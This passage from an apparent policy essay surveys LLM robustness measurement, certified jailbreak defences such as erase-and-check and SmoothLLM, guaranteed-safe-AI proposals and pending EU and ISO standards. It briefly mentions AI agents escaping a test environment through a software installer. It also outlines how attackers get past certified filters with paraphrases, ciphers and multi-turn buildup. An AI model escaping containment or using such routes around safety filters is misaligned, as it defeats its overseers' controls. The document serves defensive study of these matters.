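*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Benchmark software often looks for an answer in one exact form, or compares the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D. A model that gives the right answer in another form gets no credit.

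One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. With the usual automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The rankings of the four open-weight models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

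This is a good reason to distrust the most dramatic early figures, especially those from multiple-choice tests. It doesn't explain the losses from typing errors, because the templates contained no typos and left the questions unchanged.

Stable averages can also hide unstable answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right with each of two templates, but a different ten wrong each time. The template decided the outcome for 20 questions, even though the score stayed the same. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on the hardest science benchmark. For the rest, the template affected whether the answer was right. Hua and colleagues treat these results as evidence of stability, which is fair for someone comparing average scores.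 But a user who asks a question once, in one form, may get a wrong answer when another form would have produced a right one.

Romanou and colleagues measure this effect directly. They score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of the scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The first part arises because some questions are harder than others, and the second because a model can answer the same question correctly in one form and wrongly in another. For example, a model might answer two questions in four forms each, getting the first right every time and the second right in two forms. Six of its eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance is 0 within the first question and 0.25 within the second, an average of 0.125, so form accounts for two-thirds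 of the total. In Brittlebench, form accounted for roughly half the variance in most open-weight models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each test once and couldn't separate the effect of form from randomness in the models' answers.

### How developers could measure ordinary robustness

A developer could take 1,000 random prompts from real users, write a harmless variation of each, and judge whether the model's answer to each version is acceptable. The developer could then calculate the share of pairs in which only one answer is acceptable. If the sample contained no such pairs, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the true share is at most about 0.3%.

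An honest user makes typos by accident rather than searching for the most damaging one as an attacker would, so the average effect is the right thing to measure. The result holds only for users and variations like those sampled, so a company would need new samples before offering its chatbot to a different group.

This test would be much cheaper than a month of expert red-teaming. NIST could add it to the Profile as a single action, and providers could share the results with companies that build on their models. Those companies would learn more about everyday failures from these results than from a jailbreak rate.

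### What can researchers prove about a language model?

Proofs for image classifiers often rely on adding random noise to the pixels. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this noise has no direct equivalent for words, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. Researchers have therefore developed methods that delete or replace parts of the text.

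#### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of the easiest to follow. It protects a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens of any kind to the end of a harmful request.

1. The program runs the filter on the whole prompt.
2. It erases the last token and runs the filter again, then erases the last two, and so on up to 20.
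3. If the filter labels any of these 21 versions harmful, the program blocks the prompt.

If the attacker added seven tokens, erasing the last seven leaves the original request. If the filter labels that request harmful, the program blocks the prompt, whatever the seven tokens were. The same proof works for every possible ending of up to 20 tokens.

The guarantee covers only the harmful requests that the filter recognises in their plain form. If the filter recognises 95% of them, the other 5% have no protection. The guarantee also doesn't show that the filter uses the right definition of "harmful".

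The cost depends on where the attacker may add text. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long including the additions, the program must check the following numbers of versions:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Maximum added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 5 | About 79 million |

More checks also cause more false alarms, because one wrong label is enough to block a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks raise the rate to 19%. The versions overlap heavily, so the real increase would be smaller, but it could still make a chatbot annoying to use.

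#### Why a limit on added words doesn't cover paraphrases

Erase-and-check could handle the 300-word jailbreak in the hypothetical case above by erasing tokens from the front of the prompt. If the passage is 400 tokens long, the program checks 401 versions of the prompt, one of which contains only the request. This works because an attacker who may only add words has to leave the harmful request in the prompt.

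An attacker can get around this guarantee by rewording the request. For example, "Tell me how to pick a lock" could become "Which tools open a door when the key is missing, and how do I use them?" Erasing parts of the second question can't produce the first, so the filter may recognise the second question, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. An attacker could also write the request in a cipher and explain the cipher in the added passage. Erasing that passage would leave only the ciphered text, which the filter might not recognise.

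A certificate for paraphrases would need a precise rule for which texts mean the same thing. Researchers can approximate that rule with lists of synonyms, but an attacker can use wording that isn't on the lists.

#### Smoothing

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, which protects the model itself. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on every copy and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. It is designed for attacks that depend on an exact string of gibberish and often fail when a few characters change.

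The original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds. In tests, the attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore uses a weaker assumption, that each changed copy stops the attack with at least a stated probability.

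With 11 copies and independent results, the majority is safe 98.8% of the time if each copy has an 80% chance of stopping the attack, but only 75% of the time if that chance is 60%. A jailbreak in plain English may survive in most copies, because a few misspellings don't change what it means. The developer also has to estimate each copy's chance of stopping an attack from known attacks, so the certificate may not hold for a new one.

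SmoothLLM also conflicts with ordinary robustness. It puts random errors into every prompt, including harmless ones, and Zhu and colleagues found that such errors make models' answers worse. Running the model 11 times also takes about 11 times as much compute.

#### Newer methods

*Provable Defense Framework* proposes removing words at random instead of changing characters. In the basic form of this idea, a filter checks many copies of a prompt, each keeping only some of the words. Suppose an attacker has replaced five words in a 100-word prompt, and each copy keeps ten words at random. About 58% of the copies will contain none of the attacker's words, so the attacker can influence at most 42% of them. If the filter would flag more than 92% of the copies of the original prompt, it will still flag a majority after the attack. But a filter will rarely be that consistent when each copy has only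 ten of the 100 words.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general. Its method needs no access to a model's weights, so a company could use it with a model it rents from someone else.

All these certificates cover a single prompt, according to *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), which extends them to conversations by combining the bounds for individual turns. This matters because many attacks build up over several turns. But combined bounds can weaken quickly. If all we know is that the chance of failure is at most 1% per turn, the chance of at least one failure in 20 turns could be as high as 20%.

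Researchers have therefore regained proofs, but only for attackers who are limited in ways that real attackers are not. Such a proof is still useful for a specific part of a defence. For example, a provider that has certified its filter against added text can have its red-teamers focus on paraphrases, ciphers and long conversations.

### Could AI systems have guarantees about harm itself?

Some researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world instead of its response to small changes in its input. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out this approach in three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. The proof may establish a probability instead of certainty.

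For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might be that blood sugar must not fall below a certain level. The verifier would try to prove that the chance of a fall below that level is less than, say, one in a million per day.

Unlike testing, a guarantee like this would cover situations the testers hadn't thought of, and it would still hold if a model could recognise tests and behave better during them. A regulator could also compare a figure of one in a million with a legal limit, which isn't possible with a report that 74 hours of red-teaming found nothing.

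#### Objections

The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model of the insulin pump leaves out exercise, the proof may be mathematically correct while the patient is still in danger. In the escape of OpenAI's agents, a proof that their test environment was sealed would likewise have been useless if it had assumed that the program for installing software worked as intended.

Writing the specification is even harder for a chatbot. Engineers can define low blood sugar with a number, but they can't define a harmful answer that way. A specification that banned all text about poisons would be precise, but it would also block answers that a pharmacist needs for work.

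Scale is the third difficulty, since existing methods for verifying neural networks can't handle the largest models. Supporters can reply that the verifier could check each action before the system carries it out, or check a program the system has written, instead of analysing the whole network. AI systems can also do a growing share of the proof writing, so the effort required is a weaker objection than it was in 2024.

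The case for guarantees is strongest where the rules are already precise, such as limits on a machine's movements or on which files an agent may open, but it is weak for open-ended conversation. A company could reasonably use proofs to restrict what its agent can do and red-teaming to test what its chatbot writes.

#### The opening in the Code

Measure 5.1 of the Code lists "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among its examples of safety mitigations. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also use the phrase "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" to describe their goal. Their co-author Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs who led the drafting of the Code.

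The entry is only an example, so no signatory has to use such techniques, and the Code doesn't define "high-assurance". But a signatory that has a guarantee can use it to argue for releasing its model. Under the Code's recitals, a provider that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should also count as advancing the state of the art.

The signatory would still have to test its mitigations under attack and describe the guarantee's limitations in the Model Report. For erase-and-check, it would have to say that the guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases or harmful requests that the filter doesn't recognise. The AI Office should pay particular attention to the assumptions behind a guarantee, since SmoothLLM's original certificate was mathematically sound but relied on an assumption that rarely held.

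### Will new standards fill the gap?

No published standard yet sets a measurable robustness criterion for generative models, and the drafts in preparation seem unlikely to change this soon.

#### International standards

The third part of the ISO/IEC series on neural networks covers statistical methods. ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, gives 28 April 2026 as the closing date for voting on the draft. ISO lists the standard as still under development.

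The ISO/IEC (2025) draft requires organisations to specify which changes a network should withstand, set thresholds and justify them. They must test each change separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations. After release, they must regularly collect new data and repeat the assessment. The draft separates robustness inside the setting a network was designed for from robustness outside it. For example, if a speech recogniser was designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise falls inside that setting and Austrian German falls outside it.

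This would be a good framework for measuring a chatbot's ordinary robustness. ISO/IEC accepts that some systems should keep their output unchanged, while others may change it within limits, which suits generated text. For example, a company could decide that typos may reduce the share of acceptable answers by at most two percentage points. But the company would choose that figure itself, as it does under the Profile. ISO/IEC's example tasks are detection, classification and interpolation, so a chatbot's developer would also have to work out how to score free text.

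Another series, ISO/IEC 42119, deals with testing AI systems. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3*, ISO and IEC sent the final draft back to the committee in October 2025. Part 7 is meant to cover red-teaming. Even without a pass mark, a common method could make results easier to compare by requiring the test details that the Profile leaves out.

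#### European standards

CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to finish the main standards for the Act by the end of 2026. These included a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts. The first standard was approved in June 2026 and covers quality management (CEN and CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*).

Work on robustness is much less advanced. It began as half of prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness, and public comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*. The committee now appears to have separated the two subjects. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4, and the *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a separate Part 5 on robustness, which began on 4 August 2026.

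A draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is further along and may come closest to a measurable standard. It covers adversarial examples and, according to DIN, will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately deals with a given weakness. Those criteria may not be numerical, though, and may not limit how often attacks can succeed. Publication is planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

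These European drafts cover AI systems. They could help the maker of a CV-sorting tool comply with Article 15, but they wouldn't set a minimum score for the provider of a general-purpose model to meet under Article 55.

Even for AI systems, the robustness standard may arrive late. The cybersecurity standard will have taken about 26 months if it appears on time. At the same pace, the robustness standard would appear in October 2028, after Article 15 has begun to apply to every category of high-risk system. The committee may work faster, since it can reuse text from the earlier draft, but the first providers will need the standard by December 2027.
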